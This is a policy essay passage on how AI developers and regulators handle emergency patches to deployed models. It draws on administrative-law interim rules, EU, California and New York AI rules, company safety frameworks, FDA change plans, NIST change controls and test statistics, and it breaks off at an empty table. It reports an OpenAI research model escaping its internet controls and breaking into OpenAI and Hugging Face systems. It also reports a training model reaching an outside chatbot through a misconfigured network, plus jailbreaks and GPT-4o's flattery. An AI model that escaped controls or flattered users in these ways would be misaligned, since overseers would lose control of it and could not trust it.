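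White House guidance to agencies went further and covered rules that were unlawful "in the agency's current view". The Americans for Prosperity Foundation generally favours deregulation, but its *OIRA Urges Agencies to Invoke APA Good-Cause Exception for Unlawful Rules* called the good-cause exception an "alluring shortcut" for only the rarest circumstances. Engineers who are certain that a patch is correct may be similarly tempted to skip the tests, which are there partly to catch the cases where they are wrong.

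Hart-Curran and Kranz say that few agencies have relied on the memorandum's theory, and they report no court decision that directly tests it. Related rulings are mixed. In December 2025, a federal court in Massachusetts rejected a pause on wind-energy approvals, holding that an instruction from the president was not a sufficient explanation. In early 2026, however, the D.C. Circuit did not require an agency to explain a change of position more fully, because the judges agreed that the law left the agency no choice. That decision may help an agency that is legally required to repeal a rule, but not one that has other options.

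The available numbers don't show that the administration skips comments unusually often. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, which found that agencies issued about 31% of final rules without notice and comment between 20 January and 31 July 2025. That is below GAO's estimates for 2003 to 2010, though the methods may differ. Hart-Curran and Kranz object mainly to the kinds of rules involved, such as those that postpone pollution limits.

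### Ackerman's escalating votes

An interim final rule remains in force if nobody acts. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed the opposite for emergency powers in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). A government could use extraordinary powers after a major terrorist attack, but they would lapse unless the legislature kept renewing them. A simple majority would be enough at first. Renewal for another two months would take 60% of the vote, the next renewal 70%, and every later one 80%, at which point a little over a fifth of legislators could end the emergency by voting against renewal.

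The main objection is to having separate emergency rules at all. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge, 2004) rejects setting aside the ordinary constitution in times of danger. An approved procedure for suspending rights may make governments more willing to suspend them, and a vote in the third month does not help someone wrongly detained in the first. In *This Is Not a War* (2004), Ackerman was more worried about the "permanent and broad-scale destruction of fundamental rights", which the expiring powers were meant to prevent.

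Votes on the USA PATRIOT Act, the main US surveillance law passed after the September 11 attacks, suggest that rising vote thresholds would do little at first and more later. In October 2001 the House of Representatives passed the act by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1, so both chambers would have cleared an 80% threshold. In December 2005 the House voted to renew the expiring parts by only 251 to 174, or 59%, although members might have voted differently under a higher threshold.

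Legislators can also avoid an expiry date by making the emergency powers permanent. *Permanent Emergency* describes how the French parliament wrote several expiring powers into ordinary law in 2017, including warrantless restrictions on people's movements. Ackerman's thresholds could encourage this, because a permanent law would need only a simple majority while a renewal would need 80%. An expiry date for a model patch would have the same weakness if the developer could make the patch permanent without a full review.

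### How far the comparison with model patches goes

Agencies and AI developers both have less reason to review a change once it is in force. The pressure has passed, the staff have newer work, and the change stays in place if they do nothing. Judging by GAO's figures, a developer's promise to review a change later is probably not enough to ensure that the review happens.

Henderson's argument about advance notice applies better to jailbreaks than to driving licences. A developer that published a planned fix for comment would tell attackers what to try before the fix was live. Developers therefore have good reason to keep the details secret until then, but much less reason afterwards.

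Agency rules get more outside scrutiny than changes to deployed AI models. Agencies publish their rules, and must also publish their reasons when they claim good cause, which is how GAO could count the unfinished ones. Most of a developer's changes to prompts and classifiers aren't listed in any public register, so nobody outside the company can calculate the same percentage. Outsiders also have fewer ways to challenge these changes. Truck drivers got a federal court to suspend a rule within seven weeks, but if a new classifier blocks a programmer's harmless requests, the programmer can usually only complain to the company or switch to a competitor.

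A developer has some advantages over an agency. It can usually retest or undo a change much faster than an agency can amend a rule. It also loses customers if a patch makes the model worse, though this mainly discourages over-refusal.

An agency learns from public comments how a rule affects people and businesses it may know little about, while a developer learns about a patch mainly by testing the model. Agencies changed 31 of the 51 rules, but because of this difference, that share cannot predict how many patches would need correcting. To estimate that, a developer would have to run the full re-evaluation on a random sample of its past emergency patches, including those that nobody had complained about.

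## What current AI rules say about urgent model changes

A US agency that must act urgently can claim a legal exception, and a court can decide whether it was entitled to one. The main rules for AI developers have no such exception. They mostly cover new model releases and the reporting of serious incidents, and an emergency patch to a model already in use may count as neither. How much review the patch needs therefore depends largely on how the developer classifies it.

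### When a fix requires a fresh assessment

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Developers can show they comply by following the voluntary safety rules in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Before putting a model on the market, a developer that signs the code assesses the model's risks and writes a Model Report explaining to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risks are acceptable.

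The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this explanation. The code's examples include a serious incident, a near miss, and further training that materially changes what the model can do or tends to do. A developer that discovers a problem has a reasonable time to update the report. But if a deliberate change to the model makes the update necessary, the developer must finish the full assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

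The code has no exception for urgent changes and doesn't make clear how this applies to a jailbreak patch. A serious jailbreak may well undermine the developer's explanation, in which case the developer would have a reasonable time to reassess the model. The patch is a deliberate change, but if it only restores the protection described in the report, the developer can argue that it doesn't undermine the explanation and needs no full assessment first. That argument is fairly safe for a stricter classifier threshold but weaker for retrained weights, because only testing would show whether the retraining had materially changed something else.

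If a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the code requires the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess it again. For a dangerous enough jailbreak, that favours taking the model offline over releasing an untested fix. The code's only allowance for haste is that a developer may send its report or update up to 15 business days late, if the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith and the developer promptly provides an interim version. The developer must still do the assessment on time.

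California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that developers must publish a report on a new model, or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, before or at the same time as they deploy it. Large developers must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. Developers don't need the state's approval to deploy.

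Under SB 53, large developers must write and publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The law itself doesn't define a substantial modification. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under SB 53, never uses the phrase "substantially modified". Readers can't tell from it whether an overnight retraining would count as a substantial modification.

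An older Californian law may apply to more patches. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* summarizes that law as requiring developers to post documentation about training data before each release of a generative AI system or a "substantial modification" to one. This law defines the term to include retraining or fine-tuning that materially changes how the system performs. But it only requires developers to describe the data and doesn't require them to test the model.

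New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The final amendments brought it closer to California's law, and both laws have the same reporting requirement for substantially modified models. Neither has a separate procedure for urgent fixes.

### What developers must report after an incident

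The three sets of rules have different deadlines for reporting incidents.

| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Other serious harm, for example to health or property | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
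| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the EU deadlines follow the AI Act. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives the two California deadlines.

The reporting deadlines run from different points. Under the EU code, the period starts when a developer learns that its model was involved in an incident. In California, it starts when the developer discovers the incident. In New York, the 72 hours start when the developer has "made or reached the determination" that a critical safety incident occurred, according to a memo by the governor reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Under that wording,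 a developer that took a week to decide would have ten days in total to report.

A jailbreak alone doesn't normally trigger any of these deadlines. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The bypass of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 had no known victims, so it probably would not have been reportable under the EU code or SB 53.

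When an incident qualifies, the EU code requires the most follow-up. Developers must gather information about the incident, report it "without undue delay" and take corrective action, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises. They must tell the AI Office what they have done or plan to do, and analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

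This is the closest thing in these laws to a retrospective review with a deadline, but it covers the incident rather than the fix. A developer could complete it without finding out whether the fix made the model refuse harmless requests or brought back an old fault.

New York will require much less in an incident report. IRMI lists four items: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. California's list is the same. A developer can provide all four without mentioning how it changed the model or what it tested.

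### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The federal government's approach is voluntary. President Trump's order gave agencies until 1 August to design a framework under which developers would work with the government before releasing a model (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). Developers would decide with officials whether a model "under development" is a "covered frontier model" (Tech Policy Press, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). They would then give the government access up to 30 days before other partners (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*).

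None of these accounts describes a procedure for changing a model already in public use, urgently or otherwise, or for reviewing the change afterwards. If a developer treated a patched model as a new one, 30 days of early access would be far too long for an emergency fix, though the developer would not have to offer the full 30 days.

The order also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. The government used different legal powers to impose the export controls that forced Fable 5 offline ten days later.

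### What the companies' own frameworks provide

OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks. Its governance framework, from May 2026, describes how the company meets the EU and California rules. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Under the governance framework, if something materially undermines OpenAI's reasons for considering a model's risks acceptable, OpenAI conducts a risk assessment and then updates the Model Report "as appropriate". One example is further training that materially changes the model's capabilities. The framework doesn't state whether the assessment must come before the changed model's release, but the EU code requires the assessment first when a deliberate change prompts the update.

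OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The first exception is looser than the one in the EU code, which applies only if the model's tendencies haven't changed either. This difference matters for emergency patches, which are usually meant to change a model's tendencies but not its capabilities. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model much more flattering without making it much more capable.

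For smaller updates, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests, such as when it releases an updated model, to decide whether it needs more safeguards or a new report. Under this wording, OpenAI may run these tests after a patch but never has to.

The governance framework has no shortened approval route for urgent changes. OpenAI has a separate incident response plan, under which staff judge how severe an incident is, contain it and look for its root cause. Afterwards, the company "may also conduct a retrospective if needed". The IRS, by comparison, requires a review after every emergency change.

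OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies on the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders that recommends safeguards for top management to accept or reject. The framework applies to incremental updates that bring unexpectedly significant gains in capability. Its first version, from December 2023, had a fast track that let staff ask the group to handle a report urgently when a severe risk developed quickly. A fast track like this shortens the wait for a review, but it doesn't authorise anyone to release a change before it is reviewed. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework.

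Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has come closest to a written procedure for emergency changes. The May 2025 version required a comprehensive new assessment once a model was notably more capable or had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements, so one small patch would not trigger it. For models that might help people build biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic had to show that it would fix jailbreaks quickly enough to stop them from meaningfully increasing an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe.

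If Anthropic couldn't introduce the required safeguards immediately, its chief executive and "responsible scaling officer" could approve interim measures. These had to give the same level of assurance but be faster or simpler to introduce. Examples included blocking answers, sending questions on one subject to a weaker model, and making monitoring more sensitive. If interim measures weren't enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model until it could meet the full standard.

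That policy specified who could approve a temporary safeguard and how good it had to be, which is more than the other frameworks do. But it covered missing safeguards, not patches with untested side effects, and it set no deadline for replacing an interim measure. Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026 with one organised around regular risk reports. The company's July 2026 promise to respond quickly to the most severe jailbreaks is separate from this policy.

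Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) provides for a further risk assessment when a model gains meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. If a model has reached one of the framework's danger thresholds, a governance body must approve the company's argument that the model is safe enough, called a safety case, before general release. The company may update the safety case and the safeguards later. The framework has no shorter process for urgent fixes and no deadline for reviewing them.

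These frameworks are mainly about what a new model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists nine elements that such policies share. They include the timing of evaluations and the conditions for halting development, but not a procedure for urgent changes to a released model.

### What OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face incident

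In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, an OpenAI research model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet. It broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, Constantin reports, it had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI paused some of its work and tightened its controls. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) describes new monitoring designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring uses about 20% more computing power, according to Constantin. In September the company disclosed six more incidents and introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

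OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees, and release to the public. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access and monitors everything they do.

The paper's main emergency measure is a system called Control Room, which can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). If Control Room fails, the output of the most capable research models also stops. The halt works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function into their own program, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

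An incident on 20 September shows why a quick stop is useful. A model in training used a misconfigured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

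The 35-second limit applies to research, where no customers lose their service. Stopping a public model is a harder decision, as it was with Fable 5.

The safety reviews also don't clearly apply to emergency patches. A public model stays public when OpenAI patches it, so it doesn't move from one stage to the next. EconoTimes and 日本時事新聞 both summarise the paper at length, but neither mentions a separate approval route for urgent fixes or a deadline for testing them fully.

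The paper has firmer rules on investigating incidents than the May framework. OpenAI investigates any safeguard failure, even if no one was harmed, and discloses it publicly where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. These rules go further than SB 53, which mostly requires a report only after serious harm. They could well cover a jailbreak that defeated a classifier, but investigating how the old safeguard failed does not test the new one.

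### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some changes to AI models in advance. A manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new application for each one, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains.

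The agency first finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found few differences from the earlier draft, apart from a broader title that covers AI in general and not just machine learning. The current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dated August 2025. A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, outlines:

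1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, specifically enough that someone can test each one.
2. **Modification protocol.** It sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The tests have pass marks that the manufacturer fixes in advance.
3. **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes might affect one another, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

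Suppose the FDA has authorised software that flags possible strokes on scans from two makes of scanner. The plan might let the manufacturer retrain the software for a third make, as long as it still detects at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. If the retrained version detects only 94%, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan, even if its engineers believe it is an improvement.

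According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), the modifications that the guidance treats as suitable for a plan include better performance on the existing task, new sources of input, and limited extensions such as use with a particular group of patients. A change that gives the device a new purpose generally falls outside a plan. The stroke software's manufacturer couldn't use its plan to make the software detect tumours, and it would generally need the FDA's agreement to lower the 95% pass mark. Whether a change outside the plan needs a new application depends on the ordinary rules.

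A repair for an unforeseen fault also falls outside the plan unless it matches a change already in it. These plans therefore cover standard changes and have no emergency route. The FDA handles urgent security flaws separately. Under its 2016 guidance, a manufacturer does not have to formally report a serious flaw if it informs customers within 30 days, releases a validated fix within 60, and meets certain other conditions.

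A developer of a general-purpose model could write a similar plan for retraining a classifier. Choosing the pass marks would be harder than for a medical device, because the stroke software has one task and a chatbot has millions of uses. A fixed test would also become less useful as attackers found methods the classifier had not been trained to block.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Does an urgent fix need a fresh review? | Is there an emergency route? | What happens afterwards? |
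|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Full assessment before release, if the change materially undermines the case for accepting the model's risks | No, but the report can be up to 15 business days late | Serious incidents reported in 2 to 15 days, final report within 60 days of resolution |
| SB 53 | New public report if the developer considers the model substantially modified | No | Critical incidents reported in 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
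| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | No | Critical incidents reported in 72 hours |
| Executive order | Voluntary early access to some new models | None described | None described |
| OpenAI | Assessment if the change materially undermines the basis for accepting the model's risks, optional lighter tests otherwise | No shortened approval in the governance framework, but a rapid stop for research models | Investigation of failed safeguards, retrospective "if needed" |
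| Anthropic, May 2025 policy (since replaced) | After a notable capability gain or six months' worth of fine-tuning | Interim safeguards approved by two named officers | No deadline for replacing them |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | If the model gains meaningful capabilities | No | Safety case may be updated, no deadline |
| FDA plan | No new application if the change is in the plan and passes its tests | No | Monitoring as set out in the plan |

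None of the AI laws or company frameworks sets a minimum test for an urgent fix, or a deadline for the developer to finish the tests it skipped. None requires anyone to check afterwards whether the change was really an emergency. Developers mostly decide for themselves whether a patch is "substantial" or "material". Many of the triggers for a new assessment concern a model's capabilities, but GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's praise of Hitler were failures of behaviour.

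Developers usually have to report an incident only if it involves serious harm. A developer that discovers a jailbreak early and releases a bad patch that blocks thousands of harmless requests may not have to report anything to any regulator.

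## A bounded emergency procedure for model changes

AI laws and company frameworks don't set a minimum test for an urgent fix or a deadline for completing any tests that were skipped, but a developer can set both. How strict the test and deadline should be depends on how much harm a quick fix prevents and how much it might cause. NIST, the US standards agency, described the same trade-off for software patches in August 2025 but gave no figures, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

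### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose a jailbreak yields 200 harmful answers a day, and a full re-evaluation of the fix takes 14 days. A developer that waits for the result allows 200 × 14 = 2,800 harmful answers. If it instead releases a patch after one day, and the patch blocks 95% of them, the total is 200 + (13 × 10) = 330, which is 2,470 fewer.

Suppose the patch has a 5% chance of causing a regression that produces 3,000 harmful answers a day on some other subject. The expected extra harm is 0.05 × 3,000 = 150 answers for each day the regression would go undetected. If it would go undetected for more than about 16 days (2,470 ÷ 150), waiting has the lower expected harm.

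A re-evaluation that starts when the patch goes live and catches any regression would finish with two days to spare. If it starts a week late, the patch will on average have done more harm than waiting would have. The case for speed therefore depends on a prompt review, but US agencies never finished more than half of the rules they had promised to revisit.

The result depends heavily on the 5% figure, which a developer can only estimate. At 10%, the patch loses its advantage after eight days, long before the re-evaluation is complete. The result is also an average, and when a patch does cause the regression, the extra harm cancels the whole saving in about 20 hours. The developer therefore needs monitoring that can detect problems within hours, as well as a review within weeks.

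Containment can prevent more harm than a quick patch. Suppose the developer needs two hours to redirect requests on the affected subject to a weaker, already reviewed model, and this cuts harmful answers to 20 a day. The 14-day total is then about 295, slightly lower than with the quick patch. Replacing the fallback with the patch would prevent only 10 more harmful answers a day, while adding an expected 150 in total from a possible regression. The developer should keep the fallback and test the patch properly.

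A rollback does as well or better if the older version resists the jailbreak, and withdrawing the model reduces its harmful answers to zero. All three measures leave users with worse service or none, which this calculation leaves out. It also treats all harmful answers as equally bad. If a single answer could help someone make a biological weapon, a patch that lets through ten a day is inadequate, and withdrawal may be the only acceptable choice.

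### What NIST's change controls require

The rules on emergency changes are well established for ordinary computer systems. NIST's catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), covers changes in control CM-3. According to CSF Tools' *CM-3*, an organisation decides which types of change to control, considers the security effects of each change before approving or rejecting it, and keeps a record. CM-3 includes unscheduled changes and repairs to vulnerabilities, so emergency patches are not exempt. For systems where a failure would do the most damage, software must block each change until the designated people approve it, and must flag proposals that have waited too long for a decision. In May 2025, someone bypassed xAI's review rule for Grok's prompt.

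NIST's *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2011, updated in 2019) covers emergencies more directly. It advises organisations to expedite reviews of unscheduled changes, and to carry out "retroactive analysis, testing, and approval" of changes made outside the process. They should also decide in advance which changes are significant enough to consider reauthorising the whole system, the nearest equivalent to a full re-evaluation. Organisations may approve some types of change in advance, such as updated antivirus signatures, but a footnote adds that they still test these before use. CrowdStrike's pattern files were much like antivirus signatures, but the company released the faulty one without testing it in a running sensor.

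NIST leaves most of the time periods for organisations to set. Under CM-3, each organisation decides how long to keep records and how often to look for unauthorised changes. The guide sets no deadline for retroactive testing, so an organisation could follow it and still allow itself a year to do the testing.

### When staff may use the emergency route

The first limit is a written list of triggers tied to severity. A developer might allow the emergency procedure for jailbreaks in the top two levels of a scale like Anthropic's, and for behaviour that is already injuring people. Without such a list, staff can call any late change an emergency, and in a real emergency they lose time arguing about whether it qualifies, as Anthropic and the US government did in June 2026.

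A list written in advance will miss some failures. Anthropic's scale covers only hacking, and few people would have thought to list flattery before April 2025. Severity is also hardest to judge in the first few hours, when the decision is most urgent. A named senior person should therefore be able to declare an emergency that isn't on the list if they give a written reason. The developer should count those cases separately.

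Before releasing any new behaviour, staff should try to contain the problem with a rollback, a fallback or a withdrawal. In January 2026 X left Grok's image editing running while it closed one gap after another, and reporters kept finding more. Containment has risks too, since an older version can have the same fault, as OpenAI's March version of GPT-4o did. Managers will also resist containment because customers notice it at once. Managers should have to record why each form of containment was inadequate before they approve an untested patch.

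### What an emergency change may touch

Staff should change the narrowest part of the system that can stop the failure. This limits side effects, such as the drop in one model's computer security score after Arif and colleagues applied their toxicity patch. A classifier rule for one subject affects fewer conversations than a new sentence in the system prompt, and both are easier to reverse and inspect than new weights.

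Retraining the weights in an emergency should require stricter conditions:

- Staff have tried the other layers or have evidence that they would fail.
- The old weights are ready to restore.
- A second person has inspected the training examples, partly because an insider's hidden preference is so hard to find in the weights afterwards.
- The developer runs a broader set of tests than it would for a prompt edit.

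Starting with the narrowest layer leaves the flaw in the model. Prompt sentences and classifier rules accumulate, and later ones can weaken earlier ones. This is tolerable for a few weeks. After that, the developer should decide whether to retrain the model through its normal process.

An emergency release should also contain only the repair. On 5 December 2025, the internet company Cloudflare was gradually releasing a new setting to protect its customers against a serious flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Engineers noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the setting, so they switched the tool off through a different system, which sent changes to the whole network within seconds. Switching off the tool exposed a bug that had been in the code for years, and customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic had failures for about 25 minutes (Cloudflare,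 2025).

The outage came from a supporting change that seemed harmless and was released through a faster route than the urgent change, which was staged. A ban on bundling therefore has to cover supporting changes too, by requiring each one to pass the emergency procedure separately. The ban also makes it harder for an insider to slip an unrelated instruction into a repair, and easier to identify the cause of a failure.

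Some repairs need several parts to change together, such as a new classifier and the software that routes requests to it. In that case, the change request should list each part and the reason the repair fails without it.

### Approval and staged rollout

Someone other than its author should approve every emergency change. An employee changed Grok's prompt in February 2025 without asking anyone, and even UCF's written procedure lets a single manager approve a planned emergency change at night. The usual objection, that finding a second person takes time, is weak in the invented example, where an hour's delay leads to about eight harmful answers and the change itself could cause 3,000 a day.

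A tired approver may still approve whatever patch is proposed. Letting approvers order containment instead would help, because they could then refuse the patch without leaving the jailbreak live.

In the example, trying the patch on 1% of users for a day prevents more harmful answers than it allows only if the chance of a regression is above about 6%. The trial leaves the other 99% of users without protection, which allows about 188 harmful answers. It prevents about 2,970 if the patch has a regression, but at a 5% chance of one, the expected number prevented is only 149. Even the 6% threshold assumes that the trial reveals the regression as quickly as a full release would, which is optimistic for rare failures.

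With the fallback in place, a day's trial results in only about ten harmful answers, because the other users are already protected. This makes a staged rollout practical. Without the fallback, the stages may have to last only hours, with longer stages for new weights because they are more likely to cause a regression.

Cloudflare decided to treat configuration changes as cautiously as software changes. Its *Code Orange*, published in May 2026, describes a system that releases most configuration changes in stages, watches for faults and automatically reverses bad changes. For some services, free customers get new versions first. An AI developer that copied this would need to check that its free users aren't the people most likely to be hurt by a harmful answer.

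### What a quick test can rule out

The minimum test set should be ready before the emergency, and nobody should adjust it after seeing the patch. It should include the reported attack, reworded versions of it, harmless requests that closely resemble it (as in PatchBench), a random sample of ordinary conversations, and a test for each fault that an earlier patch fixed. Staff may tune patches to pass a fixed set and then treat a pass as proof of safety, so they need to know how little a pass can prove.

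Surgeons face the same question when an operation has had no complications so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a rule for this case. If none of *n* patients has had complications, and *n* is above 30, the risk is at most about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If each test fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. If a model passes all 300 test prompts, the developer can be fairly confident that its failure rate is below 1%.

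The required number of prompts rises quickly as the failure becomes rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how many clean results are needed.

| Failure rate to rule out | Prompts needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If the service in the example handles ten million conversations a day, a regression causing 3,000 harmful answers affects 0.03% of them. A random sample of 300 conversations would miss the regression 91% of the time. A sample of 10,000 would catch at least one harmful answer 95% of the time, if the grader recognises it. A developer with enough computing power could run that many conversations within hours.

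The 3/*n* bound is a worst case and can make a good result look poor. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5*n*) as a better single estimate, which is about 0.13% for 300 clean prompts. This estimate is useful for comparing two patches, but the worst case is more relevant when deciding whether to release one.

Adversarial prompts violate the assumption behind the bound in several ways. Testers often write many versions of the same attack, and a model that refuses one is likely to refuse the rest. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions per attack and *ρ* is how strongly their results are correlated. With 25 versions and a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts provide about as much information as 88 independent ones.

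The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Attackers look for a prompt that works and reuse it rather than choosing prompts at random, so a jailbreak that succeeds on one wording in a million can still cause harm repeatedly. As Kaur points out, a clean test places no limit on harm in real use unless the developer has reason to think that real prompts resemble the test prompts. The bound therefore suits the random sample of ordinary conversations much better than it suits the attacks.

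Attackers also learn from each refusal, so Kaur counts a red-teamer's hundred attempts, each based on the last, as one trial. A second trial must use a different person (or, for an automated attacker, a different random seed) and carry nothing over from the first. Even one trial can be informative if the red team usually breaks unsafe models and seldom breaks acceptable ones. For example, if it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure to break a patched model cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it breaks 85% of acceptable models rather than 10%, the same failure cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

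A developer with a newly reported jailbreak can test its red team by asking testers who haven't seen the report to attack both the unpatched and patched models. If they can't break the unpatched model, their failure to break the patched one is weak evidence that the patch works.

A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. For one small model, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single answer disagreed with the majority of 20 answers on 7.5% of prompts, and it recommends sampling at least three answers per prompt. Judging a prompt by its majority answer is too lenient for an emergency test, because a prompt that gets a harmful answer once in ten tries is still a working jailbreak. Sampling more answers does not increase the number of prompts tested. Kaur notes that Anthropic's report on Claude 2 found harm on 4 of 328 prompts after sampling five answers to each,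 but did not give the number of harmful answers, so readers can't calculate how often users would have received one.

### Break-glass access

Staff need a logged override, known as break-glass access, for times when the approval system is broken or nobody who can approve a change is reachable. *Binary Authorization for Borg* explains how this worked at Google in May 2024. Borg runs Google's software on its machines. Before starting a program that can reach sensitive data, it normally checks that an engineer other than the author has approved the code and that a signed record links the finished program to that code. Settings supplied at launch go through the same review.

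In an emergency, the procedure runs as follows:

1. A developer sets an emergency flag, which overrides the check, and gives a written justification.
2. The system logs the program, the justification and a reference to a snapshot of the code.
3. It notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service.
4. At least once a day, an automatic process looks for running programs that break the rules, including those that went through the override, and tells their owners.

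Google sells a similar tool to its cloud customers. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* explains that the tool logs every use of the override, even when the software would have passed the check anyway. This is a good rule because it also reveals people who use the override out of habit. Google Cloud's *Defense Evasion* treats an override as a possible attack and tells investigators to identify the account that used it and check what else that account did.

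These systems warn people about unapproved software but don't remove it. Google Cloud's *Continuous validation overview* describes a check that runs at least every 24 hours and keeps logging a violation until the software stops running. If nobody reads the log, that could take months. Google also exempts some work from review before release, including the repeated small changes involved in developing machine-learning code, for which it uses other controls. A model developer would need to make sure such an exemption ends before a model reaches the public.

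Giving fewer people break-glass access reduces misuse, but Cloudflare found that its own emergency access was too restricted to be useful during an outage. It created backup routes for 18 important services and practised with more than 200 staff in April 2026. For model changes, a developer could let many people contain a problem but allow very few to release something new without approval.

### Automatic expiry

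Every emergency change should have an end date, set when the change is approved. Otherwise it stays in place by default, as many interim rules do. Anthropic, for example, announced no date for deciding whether users still needed its June classifier.

When a patch expires, the jailbreak it blocked could work again. To prevent this, the service should revert to the containment that staff chose during the emergency, such as the fallback model, and never to the vulnerable version. Engineers should test the reversion beforehand, since it is also a change. Managers also have a reason to finish the review on time, because they would otherwise lose the better model.

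Developers may instead keep renewing the patch. Each renewal could require a more senior approver, much as Ackerman's proposal for emergency powers requires a larger majority for each extension. Only a full re-evaluation should make a patch permanent.

Some of these limits are based on established IT practice, while others are inferred from failures in earlier cases and have no comparable track record.

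| Limit | Established practice | Inference for AI models |
|---|---|---|
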